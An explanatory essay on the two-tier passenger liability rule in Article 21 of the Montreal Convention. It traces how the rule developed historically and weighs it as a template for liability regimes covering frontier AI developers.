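# The Montreal Convention's two-tier airline liability as a model for frontier AI

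## Accident liability rules and why aviation's are considered for AI

The Montreal Convention, a 1999 treaty, governs what an airline owes when a passenger dies or is injured on an international flight. It came into force in 2003 and had 139 parties by 2023 (Scott and Hartmann, *International aviation law on liability*, 2024). Article 21 divides each claim at a fixed sum. The airline must pay damages up to that sum whether or not it was negligent, and must also pay the rest unless it proves that it was not negligent.

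Legislators and scholars are looking for a liability rule for the most powerful AI models, where a victim may be unable to show what went wrong inside a system that somebody else built. Article 21 of the Montreal Convention is a possible template. A similar law for AI could guarantee victims a first sum without proof of fault. The developer would be liable for the rest of the damages unless it proved that it had taken care, by showing that it complied with safety requirements.

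### One accident under three rules

Most accident law is tort law, which an article in Lawfare describes as the body of law that lets people sue in civil courts for compensation when negligent or dangerous activities have harmed them. Suppose a lift in an office building drops two floors and injures a visitor's back. Her hospital bills and lost wages come to $400,000. The fall wrecked the control unit, and nobody can find out why the brakes failed.

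Under **negligence**, the visitor must prove that the owner failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the fall. Courts often judge what is reasonable with the Learned Hand formula, named after an American judge. An article in Harvard JOLT, a law and technology journal, gives it as B < P × L. A party is negligent if it skips a precaution that would have cost less (B) than the probability of the accident (P) times the loss (L). Suppose a brake inspection costs $1,000 and removes a 1 per cent chance of a $400,000 injury. The expected loss is $4,000, so an owner who skips the inspection is negligent. But the visitor has the burden of proof, meaning she must convince the court on disputed points. She doesn't know whether anyone inspected the brakes and can't show that a missed inspection caused the fall, so she loses the case and bears the whole $400,000 loss.

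**Strict liability** is a duty to pay for harm whether or not the defendant was careless. If a lift falls and injures a visitor, she has to prove only that it fell and that the fall injured her. The owner must pay even if its inspection record is spotless. A few defences usually remain. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), which proposes a nuclear-style regime for AI, uses the term for rules that remove most defences about the developer's fault or the claimant's conduct. The developer may still argue that it did not cause the harm, or that the claimant failed to limit her losses.

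**Presumed fault** requires the same proof from the visitor as strict liability. The law then presumes that the owner was careless, and the owner must pay unless it proves otherwise. Unlike under strict liability, the visitor gets nothing if the owner can prove its care with good evidence, such as inspection reports and an engineer's testimony that no reasonable check would have caught the defect.

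Under all three rules the visitor has to prove that the lift caused her injury. That is trivial with a lift, but causation may be the hardest part of a case involving an AI model, and reversing the burden of proof on fault does not make causation easier to prove.

Lawyers do not use "fault" and "wrongfulness" uniformly. English law treats fault as one element of wrongfulness but tends to use the two terms interchangeably, according to *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019), while US law does not distinguish them. Some common-law courts also count the social utility of the defendant's conduct (U) in the defendant's favour, so conduct is careless only if P × L > B + U. That term could matter a good deal to an AI developer, which would cite everything useful its model does.

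Product liability is another source of confusion. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) classes it as a type of strict liability that requires a defect. If the visitor had to show which part of the brake was defective, she would be hardly better off than under negligence.

### Caps and thresholds

A cap is the most that a defendant can have to pay. The threshold in Article 21 is only the amount at which strict liability gives way to presumed fault. Say that the figure is $150,000 in both cases. The visitor with the $400,000 injury would then receive these sums:

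| Rule | Evidence shows that the owner was careless | Nobody can explain the fall | The owner proves that it took care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $400,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Presumed fault | $400,000 | $400,000 | $0 |
| Strict liability | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Strict liability with a cap of $150,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Strict liability up to a threshold of $150,000, presumed fault above it | $400,000 | $400,000 | $150,000 |

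The visitor loses $250,000 under the cap regardless of the evidence, but under the threshold she loses it only if the owner can prove it was careful. For a smaller claim, such as $60,000 for a broken arm, the two-tier rule in the last row is strict liability, so the owner must pay even if it was careful.

The original cap on airline liability, set in 1929, was $8,300 per passenger, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *Legal challenges in autonomous flight*. The Montreal Convention of 1999 replaced this kind of limit with strict liability up to 100,000 SDR, a figure that later revisions have raised, and presumed liability without limit above it. The SDR, or Special Drawing Right, is the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, and its value is based on a basket of dollars, euros, yen, pounds and renminbi (IMF, *SDR Valuation*, 2026). One SDR was worth $1.33687 on 3 December 2026,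 so 100,000 SDR came to about $133,700 (IMF, *Currency units per SDR for December 2026*, 2026).

The early cap existed largely to protect a young industry. Scott and Hartmann explain that without a limit, a single crash could have bankrupted an airline or made its insurance unaffordable, and that a limit made the risk foreseeable. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* applies the same reasoning to AI, defending a cap because it helps make the risk insurable.

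Even when the law sets no cap on liability, a company cannot pay more than it has. A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) calls this AI's "judgment proof problem" and cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, far more than any firm could pay. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, an essay in favour of strict liability, gives the example of an AI system that kills one million people, for which the damages would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. The comparison with airlines is somewhat weaker here because an airliner carries only a few hundred people, which roughly limits what its passengers can claim after one crash. The harm from a widely used AI model has no similar limit, so "unlimited" liability in an upper tier would be worth less to AI victims than to airline passengers, at least in the largest disasters.

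### Why fault is hard to prove against an AI developer

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A statute needs a more precise definition, and the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), an advocacy group's summary of model legislation, uses three criteria. The model must be capable across multiple cognitive domains, have been trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOPs (single arithmetic operations), and be powerful enough to cause catastrophic harm. The developer is the company that trains a model, and the deployer is the company that puts it to use, such as a clinic that runs a medical chatbot on a licensed model. The same company may be both developer and deployer.

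A victim who has to prove that a frontier AI company was careless faces several obstacles. The first is that the systems are opaque. Training produces a model's behaviour by adjusting a vast set of numbers, and engineers cannot simply read from those numbers why the model gave a particular answer. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* quotes an expert group that advised the European Commission as warning that retracing how an AI system got from its input to its output "may be difficult, very time-consuming and expensive".

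The developer also holds most of the evidence that does exist. The Future of Life Institute, which is campaigning for strict liability and so has an interest in stressing this problem, uses the slogan "Victims can't prove what they can't see." Academic work supports the point. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) finds that many AI labs are not transparent enough about their safety measures, testing and governance, which makes it hard to verify safety claims or establish liability after harm.

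These two obstacles call for different remedies. A court can order a developer to hand over its test results, but not to produce an explanation that nobody has. Presumed fault helps the victim with both, because the developer has to produce its records and bears the loss if they are inconclusive. Strict liability removes the need to ask whether the developer took care. *Acting with AI* (2026) generally favours keeping an inquiry into fault where courts can reconstruct how a person and an AI system worked together, but concedes that strict liability compensates victims better where that evidence is genuinely unavailable.

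Liability is also harder to assign when several companies are involved. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical advice chatbot on an American company's open model. If the chatbot gives out false health information, the local firm's liability may be fairly clear, but the American developer's remains unsettled. Each company can blame the other, and the patient may not know which of them made the mistake. According to the Future of Life Institute, developers also use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller businesses that have little ability to test or fix the underlying model.

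The chatbot example also crosses a border, as harm from AI often may. The victim then has to find out which country's courts will hear the case and which country's law applies before anyone can address the question of care. Tran mentions an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal; the claim did not go ahead. Aviation faced the same problem in the 1920s. According to Scott and Hartmann, passengers needed to know their rights whichever airline they chose and whichever borders they crossed, airlines wanted legal certainty, and a treaty met both needs.

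Good evidence would not solve every problem with negligence claims. LawAI, a legal research institute, predicts in a post that courts will ask only whether an AI company used well-established safety practices and alignment techniques (methods for making a model behave as intended). They would probably not ask whether it was reasonable to build the system at all, given how little anyone knew about making it safe. Similarly, a court in a road accident case asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether she should have bought a smaller car. If proof of care is a defence in the upper tier of a two-tier rule, and care means established practice, a developer that took all the customary precautions would escape upper-tier liability even where those precautions were plainly inadequate.

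### What others have proposed

Most of the published debate is about whether liability should be strict or based on some form of fault. Supporters of strict liability compare frontier AI to activities that the law already treats as abnormally dangerous. The examples in the Noema essay are blasting with dynamite and keeping wild animals.

Cecil Abungu and colleagues reject the comparison in *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should reconsider its embrace of strict liability*, an Effective Altruism Forum post. They argue that when courts made users of dynamite strictly liable, it had already hurt people and everyone agreed it was dangerous, whereas experts still disagree about catastrophic risk from AI. They also think it unfair to make a developer pay regardless of its precautions when nobody yet knows how to guarantee a model's behaviour. They respond to the worry that judges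 could not work out what care requires of an AI company by saying that American courts have coped with engineering evidence about chainsaws.

Readers sharply disputed the fairness argument in the comments below the post. One wrote that if nobody can make these systems safe, that is a reason not to build them. Another pointed out that every rule is unfair to someone, because a loss the developer escapes falls on the victim or the taxpayer. This seems right, and it considerably weakens the case against strict liability. The objection about risk is also weaker than it looks, at least for a lower tier, because a modest guaranteed sum does not depend on any view about catastrophe.

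Where nobody can prove malicious intent, Abungu and colleagues instead recommend fault-based liability with a reversed burden of proof, which they say already applies when people sue airlines for accidents. Their post is the closest published precedent for using the airline rule, but it adopts only the upper tier, with no threshold and no strict liability below it. The omission matters most to people with ordinary losses. In another comment on the post, a reader argued that for low-to-moderate harms the realistic choices are strict liability and de facto immunity. A victim who has lost a few thousand dollars will not pay experts to argue over a developer's safety testing, whoever has the burden of proof. The same reader preferred a comparison with motor insurance, with no-fault cover for most harms and a fault-based supplement for extremely high damages. That model also has two tiers, but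 it is not based on the Convention, and users of AI would carry most of the insurance.

The Future of Life Institute's bill would make developers strictly liable only for catastrophic harm, such as the deaths of at least 100 people or property damage of $1 billion or more, and leave smaller harms to existing law. After such a disaster, a developer could be strictly liable for full compensation. Article 21 of the Montreal Convention instead imposes strict liability for the first part of each person's claim, however few people were hurt.

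No published proposal appears to use Article 21, with both its tiers, as the model for frontier AI, so the transfer is still an idea to be tested. Tran compares AI with vaccine injuries, financial crises, nuclear power and environmental damage, but not with airline liability. Legal discussions of the Convention and autonomy concern aircraft without pilots, as in Stovold and Wilson's *Autonomous aircraft and the Montreal Convention 1999* (2026).

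One difficulty in applying the Montreal Convention's model to AI is that Article 21 protects passengers, who have a contract with an airline. For people on the ground harmed by a falling aircraft, Scott and Hartmann point to a separate 1952 treaty or to national law. Someone who pays for an AI service resembles the passenger, but someone who falls ill because a stranger used a model to make a pathogen has no contract with the developer and may never have used AI.

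## Article 21 of the Montreal Convention: how the two tiers work

Suppose a surgeon flies from Paris to Toronto. As the aircraft lands, an overhead locker bursts open and a heavy case crushes her hand, ending her career. Her medical costs and lost earnings come to 1,000,000 SDR, or about $1.34 million. Article 17 of the Montreal Convention determines whether the airline is liable to her at all, and Article 21 determines how much of the loss it can avoid paying by proving that it took care.

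The Convention covers her flight because France and Canada both belong to it. Under Article 1, a journey is international if it runs between two member states, or if it begins and ends in one member state with an agreed stop in any other country. The treaty had 143 parties by February 2026, according to training slides from ICAO, the UN agency that keeps the treaty (*International Air Law Treaty Workshop*, 2026). Scott and Hartmann note that the European Union applies the same rules to flights within a single EU country, so a passenger flying from Paris to Nice has the same rights.

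### The trigger in Article 17

Article 17(1) of the Montreal Convention makes the "carrier", meaning the airline, liable for a passenger's death or bodily injury "upon condition only" that the accident that caused it happened on board or while the passenger was boarding or leaving the aircraft. The claimant therefore has to prove the accident, the death or injury, and where the accident happened, as Harakas explains in *Air Carrier Liability for Passenger Injury or Death Occurring During International Carriage*, a chapter for aviation litigators. The full treaty text is in a schedule to the Irish parliament's *Air Navigation and Transport (International Conventions) Act 2004*, which made the Convention part of Irish law.

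Courts generally take "accident" to mean an unexpected or unusual event external to the passenger. A locker bursting open easily qualifies. The surgeon does not have to show why the latch failed or who last checked it.

Delegates at the 1999 conference discussed adding mental injury but could not agree, so they kept the old wording, "bodily injury". American courts refuse compensation for mental anguish alone, so a passenger who spends ten minutes believing the aircraft is about to crash, and then lands unhurt, recovers nothing in those courts.

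Harakas reports that courts decide whether a passenger was boarding or leaving the aircraft by looking at what she was doing, how close she was to the aircraft and how much the airline controlled her movements. A passenger who had got up to join the queue at the gate could count as boarding, but one who suffered distress at the luggage carousel was no longer leaving the aircraft.

### Below and above the threshold

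Once the surgeon has met the requirements of Article 17, Article 21 divides her claim into two tiers at a set threshold. That threshold has been 151,880 SDR, about $203,000, since 28 December 2024, according to ICAO's *2024 Revised Limits of Liability Under the Montreal Convention 1999* (2024).

Article 21(1) covers the part of her loss up to that figure, for which the airline "shall not be able to exclude or limit its liability". A perfect maintenance record makes no difference. Nor does the small print on her ticket, because Article 26 voids any term that relieves the airline of liability or sets a lower limit, though Article 25 lets an airline promise more. The surgeon still has to prove what she lost. The US State Department, in a letter printed in the U.S. Senate's *Convention for International Carriage by Air* (2000), described the lower tier as strict liability for "proven damages",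 so a passenger with a 5,000 SDR injury gets 5,000 SDR.

The remaining 848,120 SDR falls under Article 21(2), where the airline has two defences:

- **No negligence.** The airline proves that neither it nor any of its servants or agents caused the damage by being negligent or by some other "wrongful act or omission".
- **A third party's wrong.** The airline proves that a third party's negligence or other wrong was the sole cause of the damage.

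If it proves either one, it owes the surgeon 151,880 SDR. Otherwise it owes the full 1,000,000 SDR.

In the English county court judgment *Wuchner v British Airways*, Saunders (2024) gives the usual reason for putting the burden of proof on the airline, which is that the airline often knows how the accident happened and how its own operations work, and the passenger does not. Saunders also notes that the Convention does not define negligence, so national courts apply their own law. The same inspection record might therefore satisfy a judge in one country but not in another. The treaty also has no list of safety requirements that an airline could meet to prove it took care.

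People often mistake the threshold for a cap, partly because official documents call it a limit. Article 24 of the treaty refers to the sums in Article 21 as "limits of liability", and ICAO's news release *International air travel liability limits set to increase, enhancing customer compensation* (2024) calls 151,880 SDR the "limit for death or bodily injury". ICAO also publishes the threshold in the same table as the sums in Article 22, which are caps in most cases, such as 1,519 SDR for a passenger's lost baggage.

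The standard ticket notice is clearer. As quoted in *Montreal Convention* (2024), a memorandum from IATA, the airlines' trade association, it states that there are "no financial limits in respect of death or bodily injury". The Canadian regulator's *Notification to air carriers of upward revision of the limits of liability* (2024) uses the label "first tier", and ICAO's 2026 slides use the phrase "first threshold, higher sums recoverable".

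The threshold applies to each passenger, so the guaranteed compensation grows with the number of passengers killed or injured. If 200 passengers die in a crash and each death causes a loss of at least 151,880 SDR, the airline must pay at least 30,376,000 SDR (about $40.6 million) however careful it was. If the losses average 1,000,000 SDR and all exceed the threshold, the airline must also pay the remaining 169,624,000 SDR unless it can prove a defence.

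The guaranteed total is smaller if some losses fall short of the threshold. If 50 of the 200 passengers were elderly and their families can prove losses of only 60,000 SDR per passenger, the guaranteed total is 25,782,000 SDR. Relatives claiming for the same passenger share one threshold, because the sum is set "for each passenger".

### When the passenger was careless too

Under Article 20, the airline owes less if it proves that the passenger's negligence caused or contributed to the damage. The reduction matches the passenger's contribution, up to 100 per cent. This rule expressly applies to the lower tier as well as the upper one. In the letter that went to the U.S. Senate, the State Department called it the only exception to strict liability for the first 100,000 SDR.

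*Wuchner* shows how the two tiers work. In 2017 a Swiss businessman hurrying to a gate at Heathrow slipped in a pool of liqueur from a bottle that another passenger had dropped. He claimed more than £5 million, mostly for past and future loss of earnings. British Airways accepted that he had been boarding and that it was liable under Article 17, but argued that it owed no more than the threshold, then worth about £120,000. Saunders put 20 per cent of the blame on the passenger for rushing and not looking, and held the airline liable for 80 per cent of whatever loss he could later prove, without limit. If he proved a loss of £5 million, he would receive £4 million.

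The parties also disagreed about whether to deduct for a passenger's own fault before or after applying the threshold. Suppose the surgeon had left her seat during the landing and a court puts her share of the fault at 20 per cent, but the airline proves that it took care. If the court takes 20 per cent off her whole loss, 800,000 SDR remains, which is still above the threshold, so she receives all 151,880 SDR. If it takes 20 per cent off the threshold instead, she receives 121,504 SDR.

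Saunders preferred to deduct the passenger's share of fault from the whole loss, relying on the order of the articles, and quoted a 1954 treatise that had reached the same answer for earlier air treaties. On that reading, a careful airline benefits from the passenger's fault only if the reduced loss drops below the threshold. But the ruling is weak authority, because British Airways had failed to prove a defence, so both methods gave the same result, and because a county court does not bind other courts.

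### "Solely": accidents with two careless parties

The airline can use the third-party defence only if the damage was "solely" due to someone else's wrong. Suppose the surgeon was injured in a runway collision, and the airline, an air traffic controller and the aircraft's manufacturer may each have been at fault. Neither the controller nor the manufacturer is the airline's agent.

| Who was careless | No-negligence defence | Third-party defence | Airline owes on a loss of 1,000,000 SDR |
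|---|---|---|---|
| The controller | Succeeds | Succeeds | 151,880 SDR |
| The controller and the manufacturer | Succeeds | Uncertain, because the text has "a third party" in the singular | 151,880 SDR |
| The controller (90 per cent) and the airline (10 per cent) | Fails | Fails | 1,000,000 SDR |
| Nobody can tell | Fails unless the airline can rule out its own negligence | Fails | 1,000,000 SDR unless it can do so |

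Any airline that can use the third-party defence could also use the no-negligence defence because, as Saunders also observes, an airline is not at fault if a third party was solely to blame. Strictly speaking, the third-party defence is therefore redundant. It may still help in practice, since an airline that can show that a controller's mistake explains the whole accident has a shorter case to argue than one that must defend its training, maintenance and crew in turn.

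The word "solely" does have a legal effect when an airline and a third party share the blame. Article 20 reduces the airline's liability in proportion to the passenger's fault. Article 21(2) has no matching reduction for a third party's fault, and "solely" makes it very hard for an airline to argue for one. An airline that was 10 per cent to blame for the collision owes the surgeon the same as one that was entirely to blame.

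That is severe for the airline, whose bill rises from 151,880 to 1,000,000 SDR because of a small mistake. But under a proportionate rule, the airline would pay only its 10 per cent share, or the threshold if that was higher, and the surgeon would have to sue the controller's employer separately for the rest, probably with the burden of proving negligence. If the purpose is to compensate people who cannot investigate the accident themselves, the all-or-nothing rule seems better, provided the airline can recover the others' shares afterwards.

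Several parties in the Heathrow case may have been careless. The passenger who dropped the bottle told nobody. The airport company, which was responsible for cleaning, took about 15 minutes to send someone. The gate staff telephoned the cleaners but had not made the area safe when the man fell. Saunders found that the gate staff could have moved the queue barrier or stood beside the puddle. Because they did neither, British Airways could not limit its liability to the threshold, and the judge made no deduction for the airport company or the passenger who dropped the bottle.

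Saunders accepted that the staff had followed the airline's procedure of calling the airport's cleaners. But the procedure was inadequate, so following it did not prove that the airline had taken care. A developer that relied on its internal safety rules under a similar AI law would run the same risk.

The airline's liability also depends on who counts as a third party. Saunders discusses a 2023 Scottish appeal, *Mather v easyJet*, about a man who fell from a wheelchair on an air bridge in Hamburg. The person pushing it worked for a non-profit organisation under contract to the airport. The court treated the helper as easyJet's agent because he or she was carrying out part of what the airline had promised the passenger. EasyJet therefore could not treat the helper's negligence as that of a third party. When courts read "agent" broadly, outsourcing does less to shield an airline from liability.

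### Paying first and recovering later

After paying the surgeon, the airline in the runway collision will want to recover 900,000 SDR from the controller's employer. Article 37 preserves any right of recourse the airline has against others but does not create one, so its chances depend on national law and on whether the other party can pay. *The Channelling of Liability under the 1999 Montreal Convention*, an undated essay, cites aviation insurers' warning at the 1999 conference that recourse can be slow and difficult.

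Directing victims to one defendant like this is called channelling. *The Channelling of Liability under the 1999 Montreal Convention* contrasts the airline rule with a 1960 treaty on nuclear accidents, under which victims may claim only against the operator of the installation. The Montreal Convention makes the airline the easiest defendant to sue but leaves others open to claims. The surgeon could still sue the aircraft's manufacturer under national product liability law and might obtain punitive damages, but she would lose the benefit of Article 21.

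Under this looser channelling, a manufacturer that has to pay the surgeon may demand reimbursement from the airline. The essay argues that the Convention does not govern such a demand, since the manufacturer was never a passenger, and that the airline would therefore lose the treaty's protection against punitive damages and unfamiliar courts. American decisions it cites support the first point, finding that the treaty creates no claim for reimbursement. The appeal court in Toulouse took a different view in 2013, after relatives of people killed in a crash sued Airbus and Airbus brought a claim against the airline, Armavia. The court held that the rules of the older Warsaw Convention left it without jurisdiction over Airbus's claim.

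The Convention has a stricter rule for the common case where a passenger buys a ticket from one airline and flies on another's aircraft. Articles 39 to 45 make both airlines liable for what happens on that flight, and the passenger may sue either or both without first working out whose mistake hurt her. Patients harmed by a chatbot that one company trained and another deployed have no equivalent right.

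These rules don't help claimants if the airline is bankrupt, so Article 50 requires states to make their airlines carry "adequate insurance" for their liability under the Convention. A country may also demand evidence of this insurance from airlines that fly there. The treaty doesn't set an amount. Insurance for the lower tier alone would not be enough, because in the crash with 200 deaths and average losses of 1,000,000 SDR, an airline that could not prove it was not negligent would owe about $267 million.

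Families may also need money long before a court rules. Under Article 28, an airline must make advance payments to meet "immediate economic needs", but only if its national law requires them. These payments are not an admission of liability, and the airline can deduct them from later damages. Harakas gives 16,000 SDR, about $21,400, as the minimum for airlines licensed in the EU. American law does not require advance payments, although many airlines make them voluntarily.

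Article 22(6) gives the airline another incentive to settle. A court may, if its own law allows, order the airline to pay the passenger's legal costs and interest on top of the damages. The airline avoids this under the treaty if it made a written offer of at least the amount eventually awarded, within six months of the accident or before the passenger sued, whichever was later. An early, realistic offer is therefore worthwhile even if the airline intends to contest the upper tier.

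### What passengers give up

In return for these advantages, passengers lose the right to sue the airline on any other basis. Article 29 applies the Convention's conditions to every action for damages, "however founded", including actions in contract or tort. The US Supreme Court had already interpreted the Warsaw Convention this way in 1999, holding that a claim for injury on board that fails under the treaty "is not available at all" under local law. The traveller who suffered terror but no physical injury therefore cannot sue for negligence instead. Article 30 gives the airline's employees and agents the same protection, so passengers cannot avoid the Convention's conditions by suing the pilot.

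Article 29 also rules out punitive damages, which courts in some countries award to punish especially bad conduct. An airline that knowingly flew a dangerous aircraft would owe its passengers full compensation and no more. This rule makes the airline's liability easier to insure, but it removes a deterrent. Losing that deterrent might matter more for AI, because some advocates of liability want it to influence how developers behave as well as to compensate victims.

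Although the Convention's remedy is exclusive, awards can differ between countries because national law determines who may sue after a death and which losses count. Under the Irish statute, for instance, a partner who lived with the dead passenger for at least three years may claim, and so may a divorced spouse, but not for mental distress. National law can also limit damages for particular kinds of loss, even though the Convention sets no overall limit. Irish law caps the total that all the relatives can receive for distress.

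The Convention also restricts where passengers can sue. Article 33 lets them sue where the airline has its legal home, its principal place of business or the office through which they bought the ticket, or at their destination. For a return ticket, the destination is where the trip began. In cases of death or injury, they may also sue in the country where the passenger had her permanent home, if the airline, itself or through a partner airline, flies there and does business from premises there. The United States pressed for this addition so that nearly all its residents could use American courts.

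If the surgeon lives in Chicago, she can probably sue in the United States even though her flight went from France to Canada. Article 49 voids any term agreed before the accident that would take this choice away. An American court could still dismiss her case, though. Harakas reports that the first American court to consider the question under the Montreal Convention used a doctrine that lets judges send cases to a more convenient country to dismiss a case that Article 33 allowed it to hear.

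Finally, passengers have only two years to sue. Under Article 35 the period runs from the day the aircraft arrived, the day it should have arrived or the day the journey stopped, and after that the right to damages is "extinguished". The law of the court hearing the case governs how to count the period, but the treaty has no exception for injuries discovered later. This rarely matters after a crash, when everyone knows the date and usually who was hurt. The time limit would suit AI much less well, because people might take years to trace an illness to a model's false medical advice.

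## The 100,000 SDR threshold: where it came from and how it is revised

The Montreal Convention, adopted in 1999, set the threshold in Article 21 at 100,000 SDR. Governments had first agreed on that sum in 1975 as a cap on liability, and airlines turned it into a threshold in the 1990s. Airlines have faced a presumption of fault, the rule that applies above the threshold, since 1929. They have faced strict liability, the rule that applies below it, since 1966 on flights serving the United States.

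### Presumed fault under a cap

Under Article 20(1) of the Warsaw Convention of 1929, an airline was liable unless it proved that it had taken "all necessary measures" to avoid the damage, or that it could not have taken them. Article 22 capped damages at 125,000 francs per passenger. A passenger who wanted more had to prove wilful misconduct, which roughly means deliberate or reckless wrongdoing by the airline. The Montreal Convention moved the presumption of fault from damages below the cap to damages above its own threshold.

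The treaty defined the franc as a fixed weight of gold, so the cap should have kept some of its value as prices rose. Moore explains in *The New Montreal Liability Convention, Major Changes in International Air Law* that the United States first froze the value of gold and then abandoned the gold standard, which left the cap in dollars stuck at an official rate from 1958. The cap is usually converted to $8,300, though the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Order on Discussion Authority Regarding Limits and Conditions of Passenger Liability* (1995) gives about $10,000.

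The Hague Protocol of 1955 doubled the cap to $16,600. American officials still thought this was too low, according to the State Department's letter to the U.S. Senate. They considered pairing the Protocol with an insurance scheme, funded through ticket prices, that would pay passengers a set sum for each type of injury. The insurance bill failed, largely because its sums were also too low, and the government withdrew the Protocol from the Senate. In 1965 it gave notice that the United States would leave the Warsaw Convention.

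The airlines had good reason to keep the United States in the treaty. In May 1966 the major carriers serving the country signed a voluntary agreement, and the US government withdrew its notice to leave. Barry quotes the agreement's two main terms in *Unlimited liability*. For any international journey that began, ended or had an agreed stop in the United States, the airlines raised the cap to $75,000 per passenger, including legal fees. They also gave up the "all necessary measures" defence, so they were strictly liable up to that sum.

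Moore thinks this agreement was probably illegal, because Article 32 of the Warsaw Convention voided private deals that changed the applicable law. The objection looks weak as to the sum, since Article 22 expressly allowed a passenger and an airline to agree on a higher limit by "special contract". Airlines used the same clause for every later change they made without a new treaty.

The $75,000 was still a cap, and it applied only to some passengers. Amana (2002), in the McGill University thesis *The Montreal Convention of 1999*, points out that people on the same aircraft could have different limits because their destinations differed. If two passengers died in a crash between Cairo and London, the family of the one who was due to continue to New York could claim up to $75,000 whether or not the airline was at fault. The other passenger's family might face a cap of $8,300 or $16,600, and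 could get nothing if the airline proved that it had taken all necessary measures.

### A cap of 100,000 SDR

Governments tried to raise the limit in 1971 with the Guatemala City Protocol. It would have made every airline strictly liable for up to 1,500,000 gold francs, then worth $100,000. In return, the cap would have been unbreakable, so a family could not have recovered more from the airline even by proving wilful misconduct. States could have added their own insurance schemes to supplement this compensation.

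In 1975 a conference in Montreal put the main terms of the 1971 text into another treaty, Additional Protocol No. 3, and replaced gold francs with SDRs. According to the State Department, the switch to SDRs was the only change of content. ICAO's *Additional Protocol No. 3* (1975) gives the sums in SDRs and, for some countries outside the IMF, in the old kind of gold unit. All four SDR figures appear again in the Montreal Convention.

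| What the sum covers | Protocol No. 3, in gold units | Protocol No. 3, in SDR | Montreal Convention in 1999, in SDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or injury, per passenger | 1,500,000 | 100,000, as a cap | 100,000, as a threshold |
| Delay, per passenger | 62,500 | 4,150 | 4,150 |
| Baggage, per passenger | 15,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cargo, per kilogram | 250 | 17 | 17 |

The conversion rate was about 15 gold units to one SDR, which explains odd figures such as 4,150 and 17. The figure for death and injury was round because 1,500,000 francs, exactly twelve times the 1929 cap, was already a round sum in dollars. These conversions did not require an estimate of what a death or serious injury cost.

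Protocol No. 3 also included an early protection against inflation. The cap would rise by 12,500 SDR at the end of the fifth and tenth years after the treaty took effect, unless two-thirds of the states voting at a review conference decided otherwise. The increase was therefore the default, an idea that Article 24 of the Montreal Convention later used.

The Protocol needed 30 ratifications and never took effect. In the United States, supporters proposed an insurance plan that would have added $200,000 per passenger to the airline's payment, for a total of about $300,000. The Senate did not consent to ratification in 1981, largely because of concerns about accepting any limit. A later attempt with an unlimited insurance plan also failed. By then, according to Barry, several airlines had voluntarily adopted 100,000 SDR as their cap.

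### How airlines turned the cap into a threshold

In November 1992 all Japanese airlines, with their government's approval, changed their conditions of carriage. They accepted strict liability for the first 100,000 SDR of each passenger's claim. Above that sum their liability was unlimited, but they could still avoid it by proving that they had taken all necessary measures. Amana traces the decision to Japanese domestic law, which did not limit liability. Without the change, a family could have claimed full damages after a crash between Tokyo and Osaka but would have faced a cap after a crash between Tokyo and Seoul.

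The Japanese airlines combined the presumption of fault from 1929, the waiver of the airline's defence from 1966 and the sum from 1975. Their innovation was to give up the cap, which changed how the other parts worked. Presumed fault now governed large claims, where the cap had previously made it irrelevant.

At the time, this was one of several possible repairs. *Liability in International Air Transport* (Völundardóttir, 1993), another McGill thesis, compares it with ratifying Protocol No. 3, with a remedy that Italy had adopted without consulting other states, and with a European proposal for airlines to agree on higher limits. Völundardóttir wanted a solution that every country could share, and separate national measures threatened to divide the system further.

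IATA, the airlines' trade association, wanted its members to agree on a common solution. Competitors who discuss terms together risk breaking antitrust law, so in September 1993 it asked the U.S. government for immunity. It argued that the $75,000 cap of 1966 would be over $300,000 in current dollars, but that airlines still had to keep to the old limit to fly to the United States. The U.S. Department of Transportation granted the immunity in February 1995. It reasoned that ratifying the protocols was taking too long, that airlines acting separately would leave some passengers poorly protected, and that imposing a rule unilaterally could antagonise U.S. trading partners.

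The talks began with a much larger strict liability sum than the one that became law. In 1995, 67 of the airlines meeting in Washington backed strict liability up to 250,000 SDR, FlightGlobal reported that year. This was about $365,000 at Barry's exchange rate. Passengers could have exceeded this cap only by proving wilful misconduct or through a supplementary plan set up by an airline or a government. Some airlines wanted an unbreakable cap and pointed to a recent $19 million judgment against Pan Am. Most thought a higher strict liability sum would lead to quicker and more realistic settlements.

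As the discussions continued, a number of airlines decided that it would be better to waive the cap entirely. Barry traces their decision to the litigation that followed the Soviet shooting-down of Korean Air Lines flight 007 and the bombing of Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie. Families could obtain full compensation only by proving wilful misconduct, and the airlines had spent years and a great deal of money contesting it. The cap was supposed to save airlines money, but it gave every family with a large loss a reason to try to prove wilful misconduct, and waiving it made that litigation unnecessary.

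IATA's members adopted the waiver at Kuala Lumpur in October 1995. A second agreement, in 1996, set out how to apply the waiver and restored the Japanese figure of 100,000 SDR as the limit of strict liability. Both agreements took effect in February 1997. By June 2000, 122 airlines accounting for more than 90 per cent of the world's air transport had signed the first agreement. Most also signed the second, so a few gave up the cap without accepting strict liability for the first 100,000 SDR.

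Between the Washington meeting and the final text, the strict liability sum fell by 60 per cent and the cap disappeared. This helped people with large losses, but not everyone. A family with a loss of 200,000 SDR, after an accident that the airline could prove it had taken every care to avoid, would have received the full amount under the Washington proposal but would receive only 100,000 SDR under the final agreement. If the loss was 1,000,000 SDR and nobody could explain the crash, the family would have received 250,000 SDR under the proposal and would receive the full amount under the final agreement. The airlines probably accepted the lower strict liability sum because they now faced unlimited claims above it, and Japan's airlines had already shown that such an arrangement could work.

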